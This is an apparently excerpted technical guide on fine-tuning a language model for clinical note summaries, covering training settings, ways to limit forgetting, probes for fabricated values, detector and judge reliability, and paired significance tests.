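The clinic should set aside 100 of its 200 clinician-written examples as a validation set for choosing settings. That leaves 900 examples for training and keeps the 400 held-out notes for the final test. The clinic can then run the base model on the validation notes, with a schema and about five sample summaries in the prompt. Fine-tuning is worth trying if the remaining errors follow a pattern that more examples could correct, or if the volume of notes makes long prompts too expensive.

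### Epochs and when to stop

Each extra epoch brings the model closer to reproducing its targets, including any wrong ones. It also gives the model more time to learn facts it didn't know before fine-tuning, which Gekhman and colleagues found models learn late in training.

O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose in every run. The score from an automatic judge held steady or improved through eight epochs, but general instruction-following often got worse. For one fully tuned 8-billion-parameter model, the instruction-following score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. The judge may be too lenient, because the researchers had refined the training answers until they passed the same evaluation.

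Adding new examples worked better than repeating old ones. When the researchers doubled the dataset from 5,000 to 10,000 examples and kept the amount of training the same, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. But more data doesn't fix a flaw that all the examples share, as Li and Liu's 3,500-example control showed.

Repeating examples can help a lot on other kinds of tasks. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long written-out reasoning. Every run had 51,200 updates, so runs with fewer examples trained for more epochs. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

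| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Accuracy stopped improving once a model could predict almost every training token, so Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using training accuracy to decide when to stop training. Validation loss didn't help with this decision, because it rose while accuracy improved.

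The clinic shouldn't copy this recipe. Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for one epoch completed only 24% of them, compared with 89% for those trained for 32 epochs. A four-field summary is not difficult to finish. Training on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer also worked about as well as training on correct reasoning, which suggests that the models were learning how to reason rather than learning the answers. The clinic's model would learn the answers themselves, so perfect training accuracy would mean that it had memorised every error left in the data.

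Two epochs is a sensible maximum for the clinic. It should save a checkpoint every half epoch and pick one based on slot loss and how often the model invents a value for validation notes that lack one. Even a short run may not prevent fabrication, since Li and Liu's model learned to invent amounts in a single epoch.

### Learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Larger updates teach the task faster but also change more of what the model already does.

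Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured both effects. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs with many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update), then tested the tuned models on the new task and nine general abilities. When the new task was answering chemistry questions, the settings with the best new-task score raised that score by 36.8 points and lowered general ability by 8.5 points. The settings with the best sum of the two changes raised the new-task score by 34.6 points and lowered general ability by only 1.4.

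On some tasks, careful selection of settings didn't remove the conflict between gains and losses. On bar exam questions, the best settings gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while settings that lost no more than 3 points gained only 7.3.

Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the training run itself and found none. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the runs that forgot badly. A team therefore has to test the abilities it wants to keep, but it can do so with a short search:

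1. Start with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate.
2. If general ability falls by more than 2 points, try a lower rate. Otherwise, try a higher one.
3. Keep the run with the best sum of gain and retention.
4. Try the next larger batch size at that rate, and stop if the sum doesn't improve.

This search needed 4 runs instead of 21 when applied to the existing results. It found the best settings for two of the three tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best score on the third.

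*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that a lower learning rate on a standard schedule reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the new task uncompetitive. Its own schedule, FINCH, takes smaller steps on batches with high loss and larger ones as the model approaches the targets, and it reduced forgetting by 93% on average. In the clinic's data, FINCH would take smaller steps on batches containing surprising fabrications that the audit missed, but also on those containing rare drugs that the model needs to learn.

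Joshi and colleagues didn't test LoRA, which needs higher learning rates than full fine-tuning. Across models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, O'Neill and colleagues got the lowest validation loss with learning rates of about 10⁻³ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. They chose these rates only by loss on the new task, so the clinic should treat 10⁻³ as an upper limit.

### Updating only some of the weights

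A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward part stores many of the model's facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore froze one part at a time while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of known and unknown facts.

| Weights updated | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts kept out of training |
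|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, trained on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. Updating smaller pieces of the feed-forward part gave intermediate results. The more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost. The attention-only model still learned the question-and-answer format, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, compared with 99.0% after standard tuning.

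This method suits a team that wants no new facts in the model, but the clinic would have to restrict it further. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, updating all the attention weights no longer prevented forgetting, and the researchers had to limit updates to a single attention matrix, such as the one that produces the keys. The experiment also tested only recall, so it doesn't show whether the method prevents habits such as always writing "two weeks", which a model might learn through its attention weights alone.

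### What LoRA protects and what it doesn't

LoRA freezes the original weights, which may help protect what the model knows. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) found support for this in models such as Llama 2. The paper measured how highly each base model ranked the tokens in its tuned version's answers. LoRA models mostly chose tokens that the base model would also have chosen, with changes concentrated at the start of sentences, while full fine-tuning changed tokens throughout.

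Wrong tokens in a tuned model's answers often came from training examples about similar concepts. This happened more often after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. For example, a fully fine-tuned clinic model might put a detail from one asthma patient's training summary into a different asthma patient's summary.

In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, LoRA gave much less protection. Its best version finished with 83.4% accuracy on old facts, compared with 78.0% for standard tuning.

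Ghosh and colleagues examined the wording of open-ended answers after three epochs, while Kaplan and colleagues trained until the model had learned about 95% of the new facts, then counted the old facts it had lost. Ghosh and colleagues also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. That is close to O'Neill and colleagues' best rate for full fine-tuning but only a twentieth of their best rate for LoRA. The low rate may have kept the LoRA models from learning much, which would explain why they borrowed little.

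In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss, and instruction-following declined by similar amounts with both methods. The clinic can choose LoRA to save memory, but it needs some other protection against forgetting.

### Penalising drift from an earlier model

Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while keeping its predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first trained their model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then continued training on known and unknown facts with this loss:

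L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_distill = (τ²/|M|) Σⱼ KL(softmax(tⱼ/τ) ‖ softmax(sⱼ/τ)), averaged over the examples in a batch

- L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the targets.
- tⱼ and sⱼ are the raw scores that the teacher and the model in training give to every possible token at position *j*. Softmax turns them into probabilities.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier, here between the teacher's probabilities and the model's.
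- τ is a temperature, set to 0.5, which makes the comparison concentrate on the likeliest tokens. The factor τ² adjusts the penalty's scale for the temperature.
- M is the set of positions that contain real tokens and not padding. Dividing by its size gives an average per token.
- λ, set to 1, is the weight of the penalty relative to the task loss.

Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. A teacher frozen before any tuning worked less well, possibly because it made the format harder for the model to learn.

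Methods that restrict the weights instead of the predictions preserved far fewer old facts. The table gives each method's best result.

| Method | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects important weights most) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
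| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the gap to the interference between similar subjects described earlier. A weight penalty limits how far the weights move and LoRA restricts the form of the change, but neither restriction depends on how the change affects competing answers. The distillation penalty acts directly on the answers' probabilities. Stronger elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

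A further test supports this explanation. When the researchers applied the distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, the loss of old facts was about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, it was about 10 points, the same as with standard tuning.

The researchers also tried both remedies on 15,000 of Alpaca's general instructions. They scored the answers by how often a judging model preferred them to reference answers, and tested old knowledge with 229 questions.

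| Training | Answers preferred, epoch 4 | Old facts correct, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Preference scores varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, so standard tuning and self-distillation are about equal on that measure. On the test of old facts, the two methods differ by about 13 questions. Standard tuning scored 86.9% on that test at epoch 3, higher than either remedy's final score, and then fell sharply. Stopping one epoch before the chosen checkpoint would therefore have avoided most of the loss, but a team would need to test old facts to know when to stop.

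A similarly named method, SDFT, trains a model on answers it writes itself, guided by a copy of the model that can see the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues found little difference between SDFT and ordinary tuning on two tasks after choosing settings for both gain and retention. On the bar exam questions, SDFT did better than ordinary tuning, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4.

For the clinic, the main weakness of self-distillation is that the model still learns almost everything in the targets, including anything false, so self-distillation can't replace the audits. It also requires the teacher's predictions for every batch, so full fine-tuning takes about 1.5 times as much compute.

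### Mixing in general text

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to the clinic's situation in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA to tune Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five tasks, such as writing headlines. Each task had 1,000 examples and a single prompt template.

They tried two remedies. The first was a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the base model's predictions. The second was replay, which mixes in text like the model's original training data to help the model retain what it learned from that data. For replay, they used one passage of ordinary web text per training example. The table averages the results over all tasks and model sizes.

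| Web text | β | General ability lost | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| No | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| No | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Yes | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Yes | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Yes | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Without a remedy, larger models lost more, from 9.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 20.9 at 14 billion. Combining web text with the weaker penalty prevented most of the loss and kept the full gain on the new task. That gain reflects how closely the answers resembled reference answers, so it could easily miss a wrong dose.

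Adding one passage per example doubles the amount of training, which is practical with 900 examples. If the clinic uses LoRA, it can compute the penalty without a second copy of the model, because switching off the added matrices restores the base model.

General data can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay reduced the target data small models needed to reach the same loss by a factor of up to 1.87. It also raised Llama 3.1 8B's success at navigating websites by 4.5%. Replay helped most when the original training data contained little of the target material. In the earlier coding experiments, including 10% general instructions also improved the scores.

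Plain web text is safer for the clinic than general instruction sets, which contain many questions a model can answer without reading an input. Goyal and colleagues linked such examples to weaker reliance on the input.

### Giving rare patterns more weight

Klypa and Cherednichenko designed the TOFU (Tempered Focal) loss to counter the neglect of rare patterns mentioned earlier and to limit forgetting. For a target token with probability *p*, it is

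L = −g(p) · β · ln p̃

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

The weight g(*p*) is small for tokens the model already predicts well. With γ = 2, it is about 0.03 at *p* = 0.9, 1.22 at *p* = 0.1 and 1.07 at *p* = 0.01, so moderately difficult tokens get the most weight.

The other part, p̃, is the token's probability after sharpening the distribution with a temperature β below 1 (unrelated to the β in the table above). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, β = 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. The first token then counts as nearly learned, so training pushes it up by only 0.06 instead of 0.20, which keeps the model from becoming overconfident.

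Klypa and Cherednichenko report more varied output of similar quality, but they tested for variety and general knowledge, not for faithfulness to an input. TOFU would also give a labelling error the same extra weight as a rare drug, because both are rare patterns. The clinic should try this loss only if rare values remain a problem after it has checked its labels.

### A starting configuration for the clinic

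| Setting | Starting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 900 audited examples | No setting can separate true targets from false ones |
| Method | LoRA on all linear layers, rank 32, α = 32 | Loss within 0.003 of rank 64 in O'Neill and colleagues' tests, with half the trainable weights |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴, decaying over the run | Well below the LoRA rate that minimises loss, with room to search upwards |
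| Batch size | 16 | About 56 updates per epoch, and the smallest size in Joshi and colleagues' search |
| Epochs | At most 2, with a checkpoint every half epoch | Further passes brought little benefit and more forgetting |
| Drift penalty | β = 0.001 against the base model | No loss of new-task gain in Riemer and colleagues' tests |
| General data | One passage of web text per example | Less forgetting at a small cost |
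| Loss | Ordinary fine-tuning loss | TOFU could amplify labelling errors |

No experiment has tested this exact combination, so it is only a starting point for the four-step search. Riemer and colleagues also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and their model still lost 15 points without the penalty or the web text, so the clinic shouldn't rely on the low rate alone.

The retention score in that search should cover what the clinic needs to keep, which could include abbreviations that the base model always expands correctly, requests for a single field, and notes with missing facts. If general ability still falls too far at the lowest learning rate, the clinic can raise β to 0.01. If many unknown facts remain in the targets, the clinic can limit training to one attention matrix. A team that wants its model to learn new facts, such as product documentation, should use Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation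 instead.

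## Testing the tuned model for fabrication

Most visit notes contain every fact the summary needs, so a model that invents missing facts can still do well on ordinary test notes. The clinic therefore needs probes, which are test inputs that make an invented answer easy to recognise. It can build them from its 100 validation notes and keep the 400 held-out notes for the final comparison.

The base model has to answer every probe too. If both models invent follow-up dates equally often, tuning probably isn't the cause.

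### Why both models need the same output format

The answer format alone can cause a model to fabricate. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models questions that couldn't be answered from the input and changed only the format of the answer. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and the models had to describe how people were reacting. The table gives the share of answers that contained an invented reaction.

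| Model | Free text | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.8 scored low on the required form mainly because it refused to fill it in.

The clinic should give its base and tuned models the same prompt, schema and decoding settings. If the base model answered in free text while the tuned model filled in four fields, the clinic could mistake an effect of the form for an effect of tuning. Llama's results also show that a model may fail to choose "not stated" even when the schema allows it.

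An instruction's effect can also depend on the output format. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, had models answer questions in free text, using reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Llama 3.1 8B made unsupported claims on 90% of the parts that the material didn't cover. Adding one sentence that told the model to answer only from the material cut this to 6%. But in Usman's test, an instruction not to infer sentiment made no difference to the same model when the form required a value.

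### Six kinds of probe

| Probe | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| One fact removed | A note without its follow-up sentence | "Not stated" for follow-up, other fields unchanged |
| Empty or irrelevant input | A blank note, or a notice about parking | "Not stated" in all four fields |
| Name that doesn't exist | "Continue Dorvaxil 20 mg" | The name and dose as written, with nothing added |
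| Reworded prompt | "What happened at this visit?" before a note with a missing fact | No invented fact |
| Training template with a changed meaning | "Summarise this visit note without the medication" | No medication |
| Real input from outside the templates | A discharge letter from another hospital | Only facts from the letter |

When the clinic removes a fact, it also has to remove any detail that reveals it, because a date left in the last line of the note would make "two weeks" a correct answer. If only the tuned model supplies a value for the removed fact, its training targets probably contained ungrounded values, or its training notes rarely lacked that fact. The clinic should also run the unedited notes, because a model that always writes "not stated" would pass the edited ones. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured data, counts a value given for an empty field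 as a hallucination and a missing value for a field that has one as an omission.

Some edited notes should suggest a false conclusion, as Mohammadi's test cases did. A note might say "repeat bloods in two weeks" without mentioning another appointment. If the model invents a follow-up date only for notes like this, it is inferring too much from the text. If it invents one for every note, it is adding a date by default, regardless of the text.

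Empty inputs show this default most directly. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper 301,317 recordings that contained no speech. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these outputs, which suggests the model learned them from video transcripts. In a smaller test with 200 sounds, Whisper produced text for 11.6% of 10-second clips and 62.3% of 30-second clips, so the clinic should vary the length of its irrelevant inputs.

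An invented drug name tests whether the model copies what it doesn't recognise. If the model substitutes a familiar drug, its prior is overriding the note. If it keeps the name but adds a condition that the drug supposedly treats, training on facts it didn't know may have taught it to guess. Real but rare drugs are a useful control, because a model that rejects every unusual name would otherwise look careful. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the need for such a control in its test of models as hallucination detectors. Qwen3-8B flagged about 96% of English descriptions of things that don't exist, but its accuracy on a balanced set of true and altered texts was only 54%.

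The remaining probes test how far the problem depends on the prompt or the type of note. If the model invents dates under template A but not under a paraphrase, it has probably learned to give a certain kind of answer to that template. If it lists the medication when told not to, it is responding to the familiar wording rather than the request, as with the altered prompts described earlier. Errors that appear only in letters from another hospital suggest that the training notes were too narrow. A person has to check the outputs for those letters, since nobody has planted a known gap in the letters.

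### Counting phrases that recur

The cheapest check needs no labels and no second detector. Summaries of unrelated patients shouldn't keep sharing details that their notes don't contain, so the clinic can look for such details with a short script:

1. Run both models on the same probes.
2. Remove field names and other fixed text from the outputs, and write numbers in one style, so that "2 weeks" and "two weeks" match.
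3. List every slot value and every phrase of three to six words, leaving out anything that also appears in that output's own note.
4. Count how many outputs contain each item. Counting outputs instead of occurrences stops one repetitive summary from dominating the list.
5. Compare the most frequent items with the base model's outputs and the training targets.

Suppose the clinic deletes the follow-up sentence from every validation note that has one, and "Follow-up in 2 weeks" appears in 41 of the tuned model's 100 outputs but in none of the base model's. The phrase can't have come from the notes, so tuning is the likely cause. Checking the training data can help narrow down the cause further.

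| Source | Share with a two-week follow-up |
|---|---|
| Training targets, all notes | 49% |
| Training targets, notes without a date | 0% |
| Tuned model, probes without a date | 41% |
| Base model, the same probes | 0% |

The training figures assume that the clinic has replaced every ungrounded date with "not stated". The tuned model's 41% is much closer to the overall share of "two weeks" than to its share for notes without a date. This suggests that the model has learned how common the phrase is but often writes it without support from the note. The clinic should add the edited notes described earlier. If it had not replaced the ungrounded dates, about 60% of the targets for notes without a date would say "two weeks", and it would need to fix those first.

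These shares are comparable only when the model samples at temperature 1, because greedy decoding doesn't reproduce them. With greedy decoding, the clinic should instead look for what the 41 notes have in common, such as the department.

The base model's count of zero also covers only one phrase, and the model might have written "as needed" or "one month" instead. The clinic should therefore count every follow-up value other than "not stated". If the tuned model invented a value in 55 outputs and the base model did so in 50, tuning would mainly have changed which value the model invents.

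Researchers in radiology have traced such phrases to the training data. Models that write reports on chest X-rays sometimes compare the image with an earlier scan they never received. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) attributes this to training on real reports, which often mention earlier scans. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) removed training sentences containing "prior" or "compar", and their model then referred to earlier scans less often.

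In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the references and instead supplied the missing history during training. They tested MedGemma-4B on images without any history and searched its reports for 33 words and phrases, such as "new" and "unchanged". At least one appeared in 43.8% of the impressions (the concluding part of a report) when the model had trained without the history, and in 25.8% when it had trained with it. The count probably includes some false alarms, because a word like "increased" can describe a single image. The comparison also has no untuned model, so it doesn't show how much of the problem tuning caused.

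A list of recurring phrases is more useful for diagnosing fabrication than for filtering it out. Barański and colleagues removed repetitive loops and listed phrases from Whisper's transcripts, which cut the word error rate from 105% to 17% in one test. But they had to leave "thank you" off the list, even though it was the most common fabrication, because people often say it. Similarly, "two weeks" is correct in about half of the clinic's summaries, so deleting it automatically would also remove correct answers.

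### Choosing a scoring method

| Method | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Fields whose fact is missing | Can't judge meaning |
| Claim-by-claim check against the input | Summaries of ordinary notes | May treat "not stated" as an unsupported claim |
| Model judge | Paraphrases and unusual requests | Results depend on the judge and its instructions |
| Uncertainty from repeated sampling | Guesses that change from run to run | Misses fabrications that the model repeats |

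Pattern matching is enough to score most missing-fact probes. Usman scored the forms with a program, because any specific value in an unanswerable field had to be invented. On ordinary notes, the same method also flags correct values. The detector in the financial study, for example, flagged figures that the base model had copied accurately.

A claim-by-claim check applies the earlier grounding audit to the model's summaries. Mohammadi tested RAGAS, a standard tool for such checks, on 20 responses. All 20 scored below perfect, including five that a person had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement because the source doesn't contain that sentence. The clinic should therefore score "not stated" separately, by checking whether the note contains the fact.

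Model judges can apply such rules, but their verdicts vary. In Mohammadi's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, some of which Haiku had written. Among Haiku's answers to parts that the material covered, Haiku found an added unsupported claim in 25% of them and Sonnet in 56%. Haiku's verdicts put its own answers 10 percentage points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B's overall, while Sonnet's put the two models about equal.

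In many of the difficult cases, the wording was stronger than the source's. For example, "many job sites prohibit bots" became "no". A clinical equivalent would be "possible pneumonia" becoming "pneumonia". The judge's instructions should explicitly cover this error, because a search for names and numbers won't find it.

The clinic should use at least two judges from different model families. Neither should be the model that wrote the clinic's silver labels, because that model would probably mark its own mistakes as correct.

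### Why repeated sampling misses a learned default

Semantic entropy is a common measure of uncertainty. The clinic would generate several summaries of one note, group the follow-up values that mean the same thing, and calculate

SE = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. Ten answers that all say "two weeks" give an entropy of 0. Five that say "two weeks" and five that say "one month" give an entropy of 1. The method treats high entropy as a sign of fabrication.

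A default learned in tuning can produce very low entropy. In the earlier derivation, after a note without a date, the model gave "two weeks" a probability of 60% and ten other values 4% each. At temperature 1, ten samples almost never all agree. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "two weeks" rises to 96%, and all ten samples agree about 65% of the time. When they all agree, the entropy is 0, the same as for a note that contains "two weeks".

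In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness on factual questions. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors whose meaning varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

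How common such errors are depends on how they are defined. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sampled three answers per question and counted an error as repeated if at least two wrong answers matched. By that standard, 59% to 77% of the errors made by Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were repeated. Disagreement between samples was nearly useless for detecting these errors, but that result is partly circular because they were defined by agreement between samples. When detection relied instead on how much the wording or meaning of whole responses varied, repeated errors were still harder to detect than other errors in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though by a smaller margin.

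*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) tries to make repeated errors detectable by changing the model. In a pilot test, Llama 3 8B gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations. The researchers then tuned models on several paraphrases of each correct answer. In another version, they used preference training that rewarded varied sets of answers over repetitive ones.

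Tuning on paraphrases raised semantic entropy more for wrong answers than for right ones. With the threshold set to accept 80% of correct answers, the share of wrong answers also accepted fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. The tuning also lowered accuracy on some tests. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 69.3% to 60.8%, although ordinary tuning lowered it further, to 55.5%. Preference training alone left it almost unchanged.

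Semantic entropy may not help with the clinic's problem. The researchers didn't test it on errors that the model had learned from its tuning data. A model that has learned to write "two weeks" might also learn to write "in a fortnight", and the method would put both answers in the same group, so it could miss the error.

Having a different model compare the summary with the note is more promising. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6%. Adding a second model's internal signals also improved their detector. The clinic could use its base model, which hasn't learned the two-week default, for this comparison, provided it passes the hand check below.

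### Why a tuned detector can share the fault

If a team trains its own detector on examples of grounded and ungrounded summaries, the detector can learn the error rate of its training data, just as the clinic's model learned how often "two weeks" appeared.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared seven detection methods on 6,461 examples from six kinds of task. The best of the tuned detectors had trained on RAGTruth, a dataset in which hallucinations are rare. Its F1 was 0.84 on RAGTruth's summaries but only 0.32 and 0.36 on two other sets of summaries, where it flagged too few hallucinations. Another detector, PsiloQA, had trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations, so it flagged far too much when hallucinations were rare. Its F1 was 0.07 on answers based on a supplied passage.

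GPT-5-mini, which the researchers prompted to reason about each answer but did not tune, performed more consistently across the six tasks. Its F1 ranged from 0.40 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 to 0.87 for the RAGTruth detector. These scores partly reflect mistakes in the benchmark. GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of the passages that people had marked, and another model attributed 64% of those misses to labelling errors, though nobody checked that classification by hand.

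Qiu and colleagues found a similar limit when they tuned Qwen3 models on synthetic errors. Detection improved on their own benchmark and on outside Chinese texts, but got worse on outside English texts and on records of AI agents at work. The training data included English and agent examples, so unfamiliarity with the language or task doesn't explain the drop. They suspect the outside tests contained different kinds of errors.

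A detector tuned on the clinic's silver summaries could therefore learn to accept "two weeks" as normal. A judge model prompted to compare each claim with the note is a safer starting point.

### Checking the detector by hand

Suppose the clinic runs 100 probes of each kind and its detector flags 120 of the tuned model's 600 outputs. A clinician reads 40 flagged and 60 unflagged outputs in random order, without knowing which ones the detector flagged.

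| Detector's verdict | Outputs | Read by hand | With a fabrication | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 40 | 32 | 96 |
| Not flagged | 480 | 60 | 3 | 24 |

A fifth of the detector's flags are wrong, and it misses about a fifth of the fabricated outputs. The clinic would not see these errors if it compared only the totals, because the detector flagged 120 outputs and an estimated 120 were fabricated. The estimate for missed cases is rough because it depends on only three outputs.

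The clinic needs to repeat this check for the base model. If the detector wrongly flags one model more often than the other, the comparison will be misleading even when the detector's average accuracy is good. The clinic should also report results separately for each kind of error. In Mohammadi's first manual check, the judge and a person agreed on 28 of 30 parts. Agreement fell to 18 of 30 after the rules were changed to distinguish a correct answer from a correct answer with an unsupported addition. The person was wrong in five of the 12 disagreements, so a second clinician should review disputed cases. Any change to the judge or its instructions requires a new check.

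Once the clinic trusts its detector, the pattern of errors can guide the next step.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tuned model repeats one value when the fact is missing | Ungrounded targets or a dominant slot value | Count that value in the targets for notes without the fact |
| Both models fill missing fields | The output format or the pre-training prior | Allow "not stated", then compare with free text |
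| A blank or irrelevant note produces a full summary | A default answer that doesn't depend on the note | Compare slot loss with the right note and a shuffled one |
| Fabrications appear under only one template | A link between the template and a kind of answer | Count departments and slot values for each template |
| A changed request gets the usual answer | Training prompts that all required the same kind of target | Look for training requests that needed different answers |
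| The model replaces or explains an invented drug name | A strong prior or training on unknown facts | Test the base model's knowledge of the facts in the targets |
| The model gets a once-familiar abbreviation wrong | Forgetting or interference from new facts | Test earlier checkpoints |
| The model repeats the labeller's misreading | Patterned errors in the silver labels | Run the labeller on the same notes |
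| Errors appear only in notes from elsewhere | Training notes that were too narrow | Compare their layout, length and abbreviations with the training notes |
| "Not stated" appears although the note has the fact | Too many "not stated" targets | Compare their share with the share of real notes that lack the fact |

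## Deciding from a small gold set whether tuning made the model worse

The 400 held-out notes with clinicians' labels can show how well the tuned model handles the clinic's ordinary work. Probes can't, because they contain far more missing facts and odd requests than that work does. Suppose the base model summarises 80% of the notes correctly and the tuned model 76%, where a summary is correct only if all four fields match the gold label. Tuning may have made the model worse, or the 400 notes may happen to suit the base model.

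### Comparing the models note by note

Both models summarise the same notes, so a batch of difficult ones lowers both scores. A comparison that uses only the two averages ignores this and overstates the uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference between the average scores of models A and B on *n* shared questions:

Var(difference) = [Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)] / n

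The covariance is large when the models do poorly on the same notes, and a large covariance makes the comparison more precise. To benefit from this, the clinic has to keep each model's result on each note.

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test of this kind, a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test. It uses only the notes that one model got right and the other got wrong. Let *b* be the number that only the base model got right and *c* the number that only the tuned model got right.

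| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 286 | 34 (*b*) |
| Base model wrong | 18 (*c*) | 62 |

If the models are equally accurate, each of the 52 changed results is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses:

p = Σₖ₌ᵦ^(b+c) C(b+c, k) / 2^(b+c)

Here C(b+c, k) is the number of ways to get *k* heads. For 34 losses and 18 gains, p is 0.018, so equally good models would produce a split at least this bad about 2% of the time. Treating the two scores as independent gives a p-value of about 0.09, and many teams would then dismiss the fall as chance. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 0.5 to 7.5 points with pairing and −1.7 to 9.7 points without it.

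A large number of changed results doesn't by itself show damage, because gains can offset losses. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with compressed versions of itself on 25,282 benchmark questions. One version changed the result on 8.7% of the questions, but its 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains nearly cancelled out. Another changed 9.0%, with 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, a difference with a p-value of about 0.00002.

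The one-sided test suits a team that only wants to know whether the model got worse. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, uses a two-sided test because either model might be better. A two-sided test would double the clinic's p-value to 0.036. The clinic should choose between the two tests before it sees the results.

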